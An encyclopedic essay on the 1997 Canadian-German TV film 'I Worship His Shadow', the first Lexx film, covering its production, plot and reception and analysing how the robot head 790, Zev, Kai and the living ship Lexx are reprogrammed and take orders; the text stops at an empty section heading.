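# "I Worship His Shadow" (1997), the first Lexx film, and its robot head 790

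## The film, its makers and its story

*I Worship His Shadow* is a Canadian-German science fiction television film. It runs about 93 minutes and is the first of the four films that opened the series *Lexx*. Paul Donovan directed it and wrote it with Jeffrey Hirschfield and Lex Gigeroff. The Canadian channel Citytv broadcast it on 18 April 1997, and the American pay channel Showtime ran the four films that year as *Tales from a Parallel Universe*. The story is about a prison break on the capital world of a religious dictatorship. In the confusion, the robot head 790 receives the mind of a love slave, and a cowardly security guard gains command of a living ship that can destroy a planet with one shot. Another 57 episodes followed the four films, ending in April 2002.

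### From a war film to The Dark Zone

Donovan worked through Salter Street Films, his production company in Halifax, Nova Scotia. Its first science fiction film, *Def-Con 4*, had done moderately well, and several later ones won praise but made little money. He then wanted to make a film about the First World War with computer-generated images, which had only recently become affordable, but he estimated that it would cost 35 million Canadian dollars, far more than he had. So in 1993 he made a four-minute tape, *The Dark Zone*, to show broadcasters what the technique could do. In the tape, a security guard named Stanley Tweedle refuses to let a ship dock because its code is invalid, and his superiors reprimand him. Broadcasters liked it so much that Donovan gave up the war film and developed the guard's story instead. The finished film includes a reworked version of the scene, which starts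 Stanley's troubles.

The go-ahead came in the summer of 1995, barely three months before shooting began. The usual budget figure for all four films is $13 million, but Tony Fawl's *LEXX: Makers*, a page on the fan site Sadgeezer written with help from Salter Street's staff, gives $12 million. Either figure works out to about $3 million a film, which was little for what Donovan had in mind.

The crew shot mainly in a former Volvo car plant on the Halifax waterfront, with further scenes at the Babelsberg studios outside Berlin. Ron Foley Macdonald, reporting from Halifax for the film magazine *Take One* in winter 1997, wrote that the crew filmed the actors and some basic sets on 35mm against blue and green screens, and that graphics firms in Halifax, Toronto and Berlin then worked over each shot. He put the computer-generated share of the screen at almost 65 per cent, while Fawl puts it at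 up to 75 per cent of each episode. Twenty animators spent fifteen months on the computer graphics. The physical sets included a corridor for the Cluster, the dictatorship's capital, which was so long that it ran out of the studio, through a dressing room and into the studio next door.

Sources disagree about the film's date. The Dutch broadcaster VPRO gives 1996, while Canadian Film Online, a database at Athabasca University, gives 1995 for this film and 1996 for the other three. Macdonald's report helps explain the 1996 date. According to Macdonald, the film had a standing-room-only screening at that year's Atlantic Film Festival, months before any channel broadcast it. The 1995 date presumably refers to the start of shooting. The year of broadcast, 1997, is the sensible date for a television film.

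### Losers in space

Donovan could not afford Hollywood writers, so he chose two local men, Gigeroff and Hirschfield, whom he called "gems in the rough". Gigeroff wrote radio comedy, took odd acting jobs and had already appeared in some of Donovan's films. Hirschfield, a playwright and actor, had been about to leave the business. He also voiced 790, the robot head.

Sources disagree about who created *Lexx*. The contents list of the July 1997 issue of the magazine *Cinefantastique*, reproduced in MovieMags' *CINEFANTASTIQUE 1997 Back Issues*, names Donovan alone. TVLine's *This Forgotten Sci-Fi Series Was Described As 'Star Trek's Evil Twin'* credits all three writers, and some lists replace Hirschfield with Paul's brother, the producer Michael Donovan. The order of events resolves most of the disagreement, because Donovan had made the tape, with the actor Brian Downey already playing Stanley,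 before he looked for writers for the series. The premise was his, and three people wrote the scripts. This fits the credit for this film in Earl Green's *Lexx: I Worship His Shadow*, an entry in the television guide theLogBook: "written by Paul Donovan with Jeffrey Hirschfield and Lex Gigeroff".

The film's makers wanted black comedy. Ten years after the broadcast, Donovan told Nader Elhefnawy of *Strange Horizons*, an online science fiction magazine, that he was tired of "do-gooders trying to save the universe in highly derivative plots". He had "always liked the idea of losers in space", which he considered the core of both *Alien* and *Dark Star*. His models for the humour were Luis Buñuel, Monty Python's *Life of Brian* and *Fires on the Plain*, Kon Ichikawa's film about Japanese soldiers in the Second World War. Gigeroff thought the moralising in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* had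 removed all the joy of the original *Star Trek*, and he wanted to bring that joy back.

None of them cared much for scientific plausibility. Hirschfield said they wanted only enough science to get through the stories, and that all anyone needs to know is that the ship has a particle accelerator and eats for fuel. Viewers are therefore unlikely to find worked-out engineering behind 790's programming or the ship's obedience, and have to infer the rules for both from what happens on screen.

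### The Divine Order and its subjects

The story is set in two universes, the Light Zone and the Dark Zone. The Divine Order, a religious dictatorship, rules the League of 20,000 Planets in the Light Zone but does not control the Dark Zone. Its leader, His Divine Shadow, is an essence that lives in one human host after another and wears each of them out. The Order's clerics keep the spent hosts' brains alive and conscious as the Divine Predecessors. The Order governs from the Cluster through massacre, compulsory worship and paperwork, and a minor breach of its rules can bring a horrible punishment. The art director, Mark Laing, based the Cluster on medieval cities, with buildings on top of layers of ruins.

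Stanley H. Tweedle is a Class 4 security guard there. He was a courier for the Ostral-B heretics, a resistance movement, until mercenaries captured him, extracted the locations of the heretics' planets and sold this information to the Order. Billions died, and the heretics call him the Arch-Traitor. Barry Bostwick of *The Rocky Horror Picture Show* plays their leader, Thodin, as a conventional hero.

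Zev Bellringer (Eva Habermann, with Lisa Hynes in the early scenes) grew up in a "wife bank". She hit the man she was supposed to marry when he rejected her, and her sentence is to become a love slave, a prisoner whose body and mind the Order remakes to serve and desire a master. 790 is a robot that operates the Lusticon, the machine that does this. Kai (Michael McManus) was the last warrior of the Brunnen-G people. He has been dead for 2,008 years and serves the Order as an assassin, without his memories. The Lexx is a cross between insect and machine that the Order has built to destroy planets. It can talk (voiced by Tom Gallant), but Elhefnawy rightly calls it "very slow on the uptake".

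### The plot

The film opens with the destruction of the Brunnen-G. Kai crashes his fighter into the bridge of His Divine Shadow's flagship and survives the impact, but His Divine Shadow kills him. According to a prophecy, a Brunnen-G will one day destroy His Divine Shadow.

Two thousand and eight years later, a prison transport reaches the Cluster carrying Zev, Thodin and a cannibal named Giggerota (Ellen Dubin). Stanley gets in trouble for asking for the correct docking code and goes on the run. Thodin has let the Order capture him so that he can attack from inside, but his bomb goes off in the wrong place and frees the Cluster Lizards, giant predators that rampage through the city. Thodin escapes with his followers. One lizard falls into the Lusticon with Zev. She comes out with a love slave's body and some of the lizard's nature, but she keeps her own mind because the mental programming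 has gone into 790's severed head instead. The head falls in love with her on sight, and she takes it along to open doors.

Zev and Stanley meet and reach the hangar where the heretics are trying to board the Lexx. Kai, whom His Divine Shadow has woken to guard the hangar, kills Thodin and chases the others into the ship. A lizard kills the remaining heretics there. As one of them dies, he passes the ship's key to Stanley, the nearest living person. On the bridge, the Lexx treats Stanley as its captain, and he orders it to leave.

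Kai follows and throws Giggerota off the bridge. He leaves for the hold before killing the others because a lizard is attacking the Divine Predecessors there. While in the hold, he recovers his memories and turns against his master. His Divine Shadow boards the ship. Stanley and Zev distract it long enough for Kai to destroy its body, but its essence escapes. The Lexx passes through a portal into the Dark Zone, loses its allegiance to the Order on the way, and destroys the ships that followed it.

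Every plan in this story goes wrong, the villains' as well as the heroes', as an anonymous writer notes in the summary at the head of *Lexx: I Worship His Shadow* (2018), a discussion on the website MetaFilter. Thodin's plan fails most completely. The writers created him as a decoy, to make viewers think that they were watching his story, then had Kai kill him, and he never appears again. Fandom, the fans' encyclopedia, records one of his lines as "My life means nothing in the great equation". Thodin was the only man who had planned to command the ship, but command goes to Stanley, whom he despised. Nobody chooses Stanley, and none of his qualities plays any part. Chris McMullen quotes Donovan on the thinking behind this in *'Lexx' appeal*, a retrospective for Space.com: "a security guard becomes captain of the most powerful force in the two universes".

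### Other versions

American viewers saw a slightly different film. Their version leaves out the scene in which the mercenary Feppo tricks and captures Stanley, which elsewhere comes between Kai's death and the events on the Cluster. The scene appears at the start of the fourth film, *Giga Shadow*. The American version also gives Thodin's bomb, which looks like a bug, a voice and a personality. Donovan explained that audiences, and his own mother, had not understood whose side Stanley was on or what the bomb was for.

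In Britain, Channel 5 split each of the four films in half. *Lexx : season 1 episodes*, a viewer's episode list on a University of York site, lists this one as airing on 19 and 26 March 1999, and *Lexx : season 1 review* (1999), on the same site, complains about the resulting abrupt endings. When the Sci Fi Channel later brought the series back to the United States, it also showed *Rated Lexx*, a four-part retelling of the first film that combined old and new footage and was narrated by the ship and 790.

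### Reception

Professional reviews are scarce. For a long time the first season had a score of 43 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes, from three positive reviews and four negative ones. By October 2026 an eighth review had raised the score to 50. The score covers all four films, and the site added most of the reviews in 2018 or later, so it is weak evidence of how critics received this film in 1997. The individual reviews are more useful. Linda Stasi of the New York *Daily News* suggested that "idiot monsters from outer space and Germany" had captured the Sci Fi Channel. *The Independent* recommended the series to people who found *Babylon 5* too cerebral, and meant this as praise. *TV Guide*'s staff objected to the screenplay's "epidemic of happenstance". The description is accurate, but the story could hardly do without coincidence, because its main character gets a planet-destroying ship by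 being in the right place.

The response was worse in Canada. Donovan told Elhefnawy that the "complete dismissal, bordering on hostility" outside the core audience had always surprised him. He remembered the Canadian press mentioning the show mostly as an example of what was wrong with Canadian production, and most Canadians, he recalled, "wished it came from another country". This is a director's memory of his own bad reviews, though he also conceded that the work had "bad special effects, bad direction, weak supporting performances, and sloppy storytelling".

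Showtime did not continue with the series. The Sci Fi Channel had no interest until a Los Angeles agent, who wanted Salter Street's money for another project, rang the head of the channel and asked her to buy it. The channel started in the middle of the second season and showed episodes out of order for months, so Americans who had missed the Showtime run saw a love-struck robot head and an undead assassin with no explanation of how they got there. The first night still drew a record rating for an hour-long programme on the channel.

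The series gained a small but persistent following. By 2001 it had more than a hundred fan sites, and fans travelled to Halifax to tour the sets. According to Den of Geek's *What Made Lexx Such a Great Cult Sci-Fi Series?*, the following stayed small because many people came across the show late at night, after the pub, and took it for camp. D. G. Valdron's *LEXX Unauthorized*, a book-length production history, prompted the reviewer for Amazing Stories to return to the first film. McMullen, writing 23 years after the last episode, calls the series "deeply underrated" but thinks the fourth season was strained and does not want a revival.

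Not everyone who has rewatched Lexx still likes it. In the 2018 MetaFilter discussion, one viewer was surprised at how well the film had aged. Another, who had loved the series as a child, had given up rewatching it because of the rape threats played for laughs and the many villains written as gay stereotypes. A third was bothered by the treatment of Zev, who is introduced as the ugliest of women and then made thin and irresistible by a machine, and asked whether "weird" was the right word for that.

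## The reprogramming of 790, Zev and Kai

The Lusticon makes a love slave in two stages, first changing the body and then the mind. Zev goes through only the first stage and 790 only the second, so neither becomes the love slave that the Order's customers pay for. The Order had made Kai its servant two thousand years earlier, using a method that worked much better but eventually failed.

### How the Lusticon works

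On the Cluster, prisoners hang from a rail on metal slabs and pass before a holographic judge, while a holographic defence lawyer recites a recorded speech with a gap for the name and the offence. In a recording of Zev's wedding, the bridegroom, who is about fifteen, calls her a cow and she punches him. Many prisoners are sentenced to death, after which the Order removes the brain, liver, lungs and a few other organs and packages the rest for reuse, according to Amazing Stories' *LEXX UNAUTHORIZED & LEXX, Season 1, Episode 1* (2021).

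About half an hour into the film, Zev pleads, "I volunteer for the protein bank!", according to Movie Mistakes, a website for film errors and quotations. The court instead gives her to a senator. The machine is to reshape her body to suit his desires and then programme her mind to serve him.

The Cluster Lizard destroys a robot as it enters the laboratory, then interrupts the first stage. Zev gets out before the second stage begins and puts the robot's severed head in her place in the machine, which evidently cannot check whose mind it is working on.

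The second-season episode "Woz" reveals that love slaves have an expiry date, after which the body breaks down and dies. Green explains in *Woz* that this is meant to keep the love slave trade in business. By this time the Cluster's Lusticon no longer exists, and Zev, whom the series now calls Xev, has 79 hours to live. 790 locates a prototype of it on the planet Woz. According to the York viewer's second-season episode list, *Lexx*, Xev first gets her original body back there with the expiry date unchanged. Only later does the machine restore her love slave's body, with a new term of 79 years. Body shape and lifespan must therefore be separate settings, and the machine can reverse at least the first.

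### Which robot lost its head

Sources disagree about what 790 was doing before the lizard arrived. Earl Green's guide entry on the film, *Lexx*, mentions only a robot that the lizard destroyed. The Amazing Stories review identifies 790 as the guard robot at Stanley's post, the one Stanley throws rubbish at from behind early in the film out of boredom. Several other summaries say 790 was operating the Lusticon.

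The best evidence that 790 operated the machine comes from the episode "Woz", in which 790 despairs because it set Xev's expiry date itself when it created her as a love slave. It could have done that only if it had been running the machine. Donovan and Gigeroff, two of the film's three writers, wrote the episode, so this is at least how they understood the story two years later.

The reviewer probably mistook the robot Stanley throws his rubbish at for 790. It is most likely another machine of the same model. The number 790 seems to refer to a model as well as a character. Fandom's *792* describes a later robot, a butler with a pencil moustache, as almost identical in appearance to "a 790", and the film's cast list credits more than one performer as a robot.

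If 790 was the operator, it was the Order's own technician, and it received the treatment that it was giving to a prisoner.

### What the programming changes in 790

Before the accident, 790 works for the Order. Afterwards it loves Zev, wants to have sex with her and helps her escape from the Order. Its feelings don't involve the senator who was supposed to own the finished love slave. Its love at first sight suggests that the programming makes it devoted, but that the person it loves is determined only afterwards.

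Most of the rest of 790 survives. It can still talk, argue and open the Cluster's doors, and it keeps a large store of general and technical knowledge. It also carries out Zev's instructions, even when they benefit its rival, Kai. In "Super Nova", the second film, Zev asks it to find Brunnis, the lost home of Kai's people, in the hope that something there can bring him back to life. 790 tells her that the search could take thousands of years, and she tells it to get started, as TV Tropes' *Recap / Lexx S 01 E 02* recounts.

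790 treats everyone except Zev with contempt. When Zev first tells Stanley that she may have some Cluster Lizard in her, he replies that he could get past that. 790 cuts in, "Don't you even think about it, fugitive. She's my woman." The word "fugitive" is left over from its old job, and 790 still classes Stanley as the Order would, even while it is helping two fugitives escape. It is adoring and crude with Zev. When asked in another first-season scene what kind of robot it is, it answers, "I am a robot that wants to live in your underpants."

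790 rarely shares what it knows with anyone but Zev, though others can sometimes bargain for it. In the second-season episode "White Trash", a family of stowaways takes over the ship. When 790 calls the youngest, a boy named Norb, inbred, he takes it apart and puts it back together, according to TV Tropes' *Season 2, Episode 8*. Later, Xev is in danger on a planet below, and 790 needs someone to wake Kai, who sleeps frozen when the crew has no use for him. It offers to help Norb repair his father's spacecraft in exchange. Once Kai is awake, 790 tries to back out by claiming that the deal did not count, but Kai insists on honouring it, according to Fandom's *Norb*. 790 apparently does not care about keeping promises to anyone but Xev once it has what it wanted.

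### Why Zev gains so little from it

790 became Zev's love slave by accident, because she needed something to put into the machine in her place when she escaped. She can tell it to look for a planet, but she cannot make it stop wanting her.

A love slave is designed both to serve its master and to desire him, and the senator would have wanted both. The Lusticon gave 790 both traits, but Zev has some use only for its service. Its desire is also possessive. It calls her "my woman" and resents any man who comes near her, including Kai, whom she loves.

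790's jealousy makes it dangerous. Chris McMullen notes in *'Lexx' appeal* that 790 would try to arrange the deaths of the crew members it was not in love with. Zev has good reasons to want them alive, since she loves one and the other commands the ship. But 790 wants Zev without caring about what she wants, so it treats them as obstacles rather than protecting them for her sake.

The episode "791" is the most extreme example. The crew finds a crashed prison ship with a headless cyborg body aboard, and 790 has itself attached to the body so that it can have sex with Xev, without asking whether she wants to. The body has residual programming of its own, and the combination, which calls itself 791, is violent and fixates on Stanley. According to Fandom's *791*, it imitates Xev's voice to lure him down to the wreck, makes him dance and threatens him with rape and death. Kai knocks it through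 an airlock and retrieves the head. 790 did not intend any of this, but Stanley nearly died because 790 had attached itself to an unknown machine to satisfy its own desire.

790's devotion does serve Xev well when her interest is simply to stay alive. It warns her about the expiry date and finds the machine that can save her, and in "White Trash" its bargain with Norb gets her rescued. Xev shows it some concern too. In "Norb", she refuses to let the others carry out a plan to save the ship until they have rescued 790. But 790's love does not depend on being useful to her. TV Tropes' *Season 2, Episode 3* describes it sitting beside Zev's liquefied remains and crying digital tears after she dies in "Terminal".

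### The human part of the robot

For most of its first two seasons, the series treats 790 as a machine, but in "Norb" the head turns out to contain a small piece of human brain. The villain Mantrid is converting the universe into copies of his drones, and some of them get aboard the ship. Only 790 knows how to destroy them, so the drones disable it by removing the tissue. According to the York viewer's *Lexx* list, this tissue allows 790 to love Xev. Kai puts it back, and 790 promptly starts insulting Stanley again. The viewer remarks that biological technology seems to need very few connections in this universe.

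790's human brain tissue helps to explain how a machine built to programme human minds could work on a robot's head. It also makes 790's love harder to remove, because taking out the tissue puts 790 out of action and Xev would lose a working helper.

In *Rated Lexx*, the retelling of the first film, the tissue comes from Squeeze Pimmel, a waitress in a bar. Someone reports her for flirting with a cleric, and the Order ships her to the Cluster, tries her and executes her. Parts of her body are then used to make 790, including its "brain cube". This fits the first film, in which the Order's courts routinely send prisoners' organs for reuse.

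790's past was nevertheless a late invention. Fandom's *Rated* describes how it came about. The Sci Fi Channel commissioned the special in the autumn of 1999 because it had bought the second season without the first. Hirschfield and Gallant were the only cast members free to work on the special, which is why 790 narrates. Donovan saw a problem in having 790 tell everyone else's past when it had none of its own, so he wrote one. A crew filmed Pimmel's scenes in one day in a Berlin bar called the Golden Nugget, without recorded dialogue.

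The channel's executives hated the result. They thought that Pimmel would confuse viewers, because the series did not mention 790's human components until late in the second season and did not hint until the third that 790 might once have been female. They had the special recut to remove about fifteen minutes and add more footage of attractive women. The original version survives in pieces on the North American DVDs.

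The story may not be true. Fandom calls 790 a "patently unreliable narrator", and within the plot 790 knows about Pimmel only because a rift in space has temporarily raised its intelligence. It expects to forget everything when it leaves the rift. "Norb" is better evidence for the human brain tissue, because the tissue is removed on screen and losing it affects what 790 can do. The series therefore establishes that 790 had human brain tissue, but viewers can accept or reject the story about the waitress.

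Either way, 790 is a cyborg, since its head contains living human tissue, though the characters and 790 itself use the word "robot". Related models combine machinery and living tissue in other proportions. The butler robot, 792, has a mechanical head on a living body, and the head carries on talking, as 790 does, after a carnivorous plant eats the body. A contributor to Movie Mistakes suggests that the Order fits such heads to the bodies of decapitated prisoners because prisoners are cheaper than machinery. This is a fan's guess, but plausible given what the Order does with its dead. If the Pimmel story is true as well, 790 was already one of the Order's victims before it took charge of the Lusticon.

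### 790 falls in love with Kai

At the start of the third season, the crew has been frozen for four thousand years, and the ship drifts towards two planets named Fire and Water. Prince, the ruler of Fire, comes aboard, questions 790 and throws it into the chasm beneath the bridge. Kai finds the damaged head and repairs it. When 790 wakes up, it loves Kai and no longer cares for Xev.

790 fell in love with Zev when it saw her on coming out of the Lusticon, and with Kai when it saw him after he repaired it. Loving whoever it sees first at startup can't be the whole explanation, because two repairs in the second season had no such effect. Norb takes 790 apart and reassembles it without winning its affection, and when Kai replaces its brain tissue, it goes on loving Xev. The fall must have damaged something more specific, perhaps its record that it loved Xev. It still needed to love somebody,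 and Kai was there. The series offers no fuller explanation.

After Zev dies, a plant creature named Lyekka uses her remains and the crew's memories to recreate her as Xev. Xev looks different because another actress, Xenia Seeberg, plays her, but 790 accepts her as the same woman and adores her as before.

Kai is an even less suitable object of devotion than Zev was. He is dead and feels nothing, and McMullen quotes him as saying, "Being dead means not having an opinion." Zev had wishes that 790 could carry out, but Kai gives it almost nothing to do, so its devotion is mostly jealousy. 790 becomes more erratic and more hostile to the others, now including Xev, and in the last episode this has consequences for the Earth.

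### Zev keeps her mind

Zev's parents had sold her to the wife bank, where computers trained her to be a perfect, obedient wife. That training failed, and so did the Lusticon, the second attempt to make her obedient.

Along with her new body, Zev gets a Cluster Lizard's strength and instinct to fight. Green's *Lexx* entry describes her spirit as fiercely independent. In "Terminal", when a group of doctors tortures her almost to death, she turns into a Cluster Lizard and kills them.

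Zev's desires change along with her body. She comes out with a strong sexual appetite, which the retrospective in Strange Horizons attributes to her conversion into a love slave. Green mentions it alongside the traits she got from the lizard. Since she never went through the mental stage, the appetite presumably came with the new body, from either the love-slave conversion or the lizard. The York viewer's first-season review, *Lexx*, comes close to saying that Zev received only the body and 790 only the mind when it has 790 getting "the other part of Zev's conversion".

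Zev's desire, unlike 790's, leaves her free to choose. She wants sex and love, but she turns Stanley down throughout, and nobody can use her desires to command her. She falls in love with Kai, who cannot love her back, and sometimes makes bad decisions because of it. Even so, Seeberg told McMullen that Xev "almost becomes the moral voice of the crew". When the ship picks up a mysterious signal, Stanley's instinct is to blow up the source, but Xev suggests going to look.

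### Kai loses his memory and gets it back

His Divine Shadow made Kai an assassin out of spite. After Kai dies at the start of the film, an officer proposes burning the body. His Divine Shadow refuses because Kai, the last of the "romantic dreamers", deserves "punishment beyond death". He takes Kai's memories and has the body preserved. The Order keeps Kai frozen and wakes him when it wants someone killed. A substance called protoblood keeps the dead body moving.

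The Lusticon adds a desire to serve, whereas His Divine Shadow takes away everything that might have given Kai a reason to refuse. The Amazing Stories review attributes Kai's obedience to the loss of his memories. Kai does not love his master and gets nothing out of his work. He kills whomever he is told to kill. In a first-season speech he lists his victims, including mothers with their babies, and adds, "I have never once shown any mercy." He is a far more reliable servant than 790, and he remains so for two thousand years.

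Kai's service ends when he recovers his memories. When His Divine Shadow took them, they went into the brain of the host he was using at the time, which the clerics later preserved among the Divine Predecessors. While protecting the Predecessors from the lizard in the Lexx's hold, Kai comes into contact with the brain of the man who killed him and regains his memories, including who he was and who murdered his people.

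The memories do not bring Kai back to life. When Xev later says he was the only one of his people to survive, he corrects her, "I did not survive." Michael McManus, who played him, was determined to keep Kai from becoming another science fiction character in search of his humanity, like the android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. He told the writers, "You wrote him dead, he stays dead." Kai therefore helps the crew without any visible feeling for them.

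Kai can also still revert to being an assassin. In "Terminal", Stanley gets the steps of the waking procedure in the wrong order, and Kai comes out of the freezer as His Divine Shadow's killer. epguides.tv's *Terminal* describes the relapse as lasting only a moment, but in that time Kai injures Stanley's heart so badly that Stanley has to pass the ship's key to Zev before the others freeze him. Nobody wanted or ordered the attack. Kai's own memories had given him a reason to reject the Order, but they had not erased what the Order had made of him, and whether he wakes as the assassin depends on whether Stanley follows the instructions.

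In "Wake the Dead", the crew takes in five teenagers who have been in suspended animation for three hundred years. One of them vandalises Kai's freezer and, as a joke, tells the apparently dead man to go on a killing spree. Kai wakes and kills all five teenagers. He is about to kill Stanley and Xev when he runs out of protoblood. They reprogramme him before giving him more, and he advises them, "Be careful how you wake me."

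People who know the Order's technology can also control Kai while he is awake. A remnant of His Divine Shadow hides in him after the first season and makes him deceive the crew. Later, Brizon, the dying official who once controlled the Order's assassins, takes Kai over and uses him to force Xev to give up part of her liver.

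## How the Lexx takes orders

Brizon, the official who takes over Kai in the second season, also designed the Lexx, according to the television database TVmaze. He needed inside knowledge of the Order's technology to control Kai, but the Lexx obeys anyone who carries its key, with or without such knowledge. In the first film, Stanley becomes the ship's captain before he knows he has the key.

### What the Order built

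The Lexx looks like a dragonfly without wings and is about the size of Manhattan. The Order grew it on the Cluster, where it fed on organs from the protein bank, according to the encyclopedia article *Lexx* (about 2008). Zev volunteers for the same bank at her trial, so the courts that supplied the love slave trade also fed the weapon. The set designer Nigel Scott did not see the series' mixture of animal and machine as friendly, and compared it to the school experiment in which a small battery makes a dead frog's legs move.

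The ship's only weapon is in its eyes. When the captain gives the order, a smooth dome on the surface of the eye flips over into an array of dishes, which releases a mass of orange-yellow particles. The Lexx's nervous system focuses them just above the ship's mouth, and they burst forward in a flat, widening wave. The wave vaporises small ships without slowing down and keeps going until it meets something massive enough to break it up, usually a planet. The Lexx can also fire weaker shots, but even the weakest seems to destroy an area the size of a city, so it would be no use for disabling an engine or guarding a border.

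The Order could already destroy planets, as the film's opening shows, but the Lexx would need only one shot. The 2008 *Lexx* article describes the ship as a deterrent that would keep the remaining heretic worlds in line through fear of instant destruction, and says the Order would destroy any that held out. The reviewer for Amazing Stories mentions only a plan to destroy heretic worlds. A deterrent works only on people who know about it, but Green's *Lexx* entry on the film calls the ship the most secret project on the Cluster. Perhaps the Order meant to reveal the ship by using it. Thodin, at least, already knew about the ship. According to Fandom's *Thodin*, he had worked with Stanley to gather information about the Lexx, which he hoped to turn against the Order one day.

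In the first film, the Order wants the Lexx simply as a weapon against rebels. Later episodes gave the ship a worse purpose. The fourth film reveals that His Divine Shadow's essence comes from the Giga Shadow, a huge insect asleep inside the Cluster and the last of a civilisation that humanity had defeated. According to TVmaze, the Lexx was eventually meant to destroy every planet with people on it and make way for a new insect era. The writers developed much of this story after the insect-like ships had been designed, using the concept art as a basis for the plot.

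The Lexx understands speech and answers in a droning male voice, with phrases such as "As you command, Stan." The series' creators compared it to a dog. It holds a good deal of information but often fails to work out what people mean. In a later episode, Stanley explains the weapon to some astronauts, and the ship mistakes the explanation for an order and destroys a moon. According to TVmaze, the ship's designers may have intended it to be dim.

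### The key

The key is a form of living energy held in one person's body. A holographic scanner on the bridge reads the captain's hand to confirm that the key is there, and from then on the captain commands the ship by voice. Unlike a fingerprint, the key can move to another body, and the scanner accepts whichever body it is in, although Green calls the key "biometric".

The key changes hands twice in the first film. Thodin has it when the heretics reach the hangar. When Kai appears, Thodin passes it to a colleague and stays to fight, presumably so that the others can still take the ship. A Cluster Lizard then kills the colleague aboard the Lexx, and the key goes to Stanley. Green writes that it transfers itself to him because he is the only other human nearby, while according to the York viewer's *Lexx* list, he gets it "in the confusion". Shortly before, Thodin had said he would be doing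 everyone a favour by killing Stanley on the spot.

The Lexx accepts whoever holds the key as its captain, regardless of whether he can fly the ship, what he wants it for or how he got the key. This helps the Order because the ship still has a captain if the first one dies in battle, but it also means that anyone who kills the captain at close quarters is likely to inherit the ship. The Order seems to have relied on keeping its enemies out of the hangar. The Lexx is the most heavily guarded project on the Cluster, yet the elite guards are missing when the heretics arrive, and only Kai comes to stop them. The ship's only internal defence is that the crew can seal the bridge.

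The third-season episode "The Key" changed the rules. Xev wants Stanley to give up command, and Kai knows of no way to transfer the key except through death. 790 then discovers that sexual climax also transfers it, as Green recounts in his *Lexx* entry on that episode. Thodin's transfer in the first film fits neither rule, since he was unhurt and had not begun to fight. Fandom points out that no other character in the series gives up the key so freely. Kai had already reached the hangar when Thodin gave up the key, so Kai's ignorance in the later episode is a little odd. The 2008 *Lexx* article accounts for Thodin's transfer by listing conscious thought as a third method. The simplest explanation is that the writers had not settled the rules in 1997. The first film shows only that a captain can hand over the key on purpose and that it can pass on when its carrier dies.

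### The ban on firing at loyal ships

The Lexx's loyalty to the Order evidently does not stop it from flying away with the people stealing it, or from accepting a captain whom the Order has condemned to death. Its loyalty matters only when the fleet gives chase. The ship will not fire its only weapon on vessels loyal to His Divine Shadow, even for its captain, so the crew cannot fight back.

According to the 2008 *Lexx* article, His Divine Shadow probably made the ship weak to limit the damage heretics could do if they captured it. The ship did not need to protect itself because he had an entire fleet to protect it. This is a guess, but the ban fits it well. The ban nearly works, because it leaves the ship defenceless while His Divine Shadow comes aboard to retake it.

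Using coordinates hidden in one of Stanley's teeth, the crew escapes into the Dark Zone through a fractal core, which Apple TV's *Lexx* synopsis describes as an anti-matter star. The passage erases the ship's allegiance. This seems to have been an unplanned side effect of the escape.

Stanley has the key both before and after the Lexx crosses through the portal, so the ship accepts him as captain throughout. Before the crossing, it will not obey his command to fire on the pursuing ships, because they belong to the Order's fleet and are loyal to His Divine Shadow, as the Lexx is. The fleet follows the Lexx through the portal and remains loyal to him, but the Lexx does not, so it now obeys the same command and destroys the ships.

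Kai destroys His Divine Shadow's body in the meantime, but this is unlikely to have ended the ban. His Divine Shadow wears out one host after another, so a safeguard that failed whenever a host died would have been little use to him.

The Lexx kept at least some of its memory after the crossing. In "Super Nova", the second film, it introduces itself and says that it grew up on the Cluster, where His Shadow rules, as Movie Mistakes records. The speech also serves as a reminder for viewers, so it is imperfect evidence, but it suggests that the ship still knows who its old master is and has only stopped serving him. Its loyalty does not come back when it returns to the Light Zone. In the fourth film, the Lexx fires on the Giga Shadow, the being it had once refused to harm, at the Cluster. The shots only free the insect from what is left of the planet, according to Fandom's *Giga Shadow*.

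The ban on firing at ships protected the regime's fleet but not people living on planets. A captain could apparently have ordered the Lexx to destroy any world in the League, even one whose people worshipped His Divine Shadow. Nobody in the first film gives such an order, so this is an inference from the rule. The inference is fairly safe, because the Order built the Lexx to kill the populations of planets and had no reason to make it refuse.

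The fleet needed the ban's protection less than planets did, because a ship that manoeuvres well enough can see the Lexx's shot coming and dodge it. Once the crossing has removed the ban, the film shows no other rule that would make the Lexx refuse its captain. Removing the ban saves the crew's lives, but it also leaves the safety of every planet in range dependent on Stanley's orders.

### Whether the ship is value-free

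The Lexx often seems to be a value-free machine, one that has no view of its own about which ends are good and serves whatever its commander wants. In "Super Nova", it calls itself "the most powerful weapon of destruction in the two universes", names Stanley as its captain and says, "I blow up planets for him." It does not explain why it blows them up or claim that Stanley deserves to be obeyed. If Thodin's colleague had lived, the ship would presumably have called him its captain instead.

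Yet the Lexx expresses a preference in the same speech, saying of the Cluster, "The food was good there." It has to eat organic matter to function, and it becomes cranky when it goes without. It either lands on a planet to scoop up food or blows the planet up and eats the pieces. According to the 2008 *Lexx* article, it also enjoys destroying planets for its own sake and sulks when it is not allowed to. TVmaze attributes this love of destruction to the ship's programming and its need to feed. Either way, the ship would rather be ordered to destroy a planet than to spare it.

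The ban is further evidence that the ship is not value-free. Before the crossing, the Lexx had a fixed commitment to one side in a war, strong enough to override its captain. A ship without values would have fired on the fleet the first time. The Order had put that commitment there, but a machine can get its values from the people who build it.

The Lexx's appetites affect its behavior much less than the ban did. It tries to follow orders no matter how hungry it is, and it fires its weapon only when the captain tells it to, though in later episodes it occasionally swallows a passing ship without telling the crew. Most of the evidence that it enjoys destruction also comes from after the first film, which is mainly about whether the ship will obey Stanley at all.

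The Lexx cares about food and likes its work, so "value-free" better describes its attitude to the people on the planets. It shows no concern for who dies when it fires. Elhefnawy, in Strange Horizons, finds a similar indifference in the series as a whole, where worlds disappear with "a word, a gesture, a move in a game" and no higher order justifies it. The crew sometimes worry about the inhabitants, and in the series they repeatedly face the dilemma of whether to let the ship feed on an inhabited world. The Lexx leaves that decision to them.

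## What the ship and 790 do in the later series

Stanley commands the Lexx for most of the series, but he loses the key at least once in every season. In "Super Nova", the second film, Giggerota bites off the hand that contains it. Apparently the bridge scanner accepts a severed hand. She then flies away in the Lexx, leaving the crew on a planet whose sun she has caused to explode, as Green's *Lexx Season 1* recounts. The crew get the ship back in time, and Giggerota dies with the planet.

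### Blackmail and accidents

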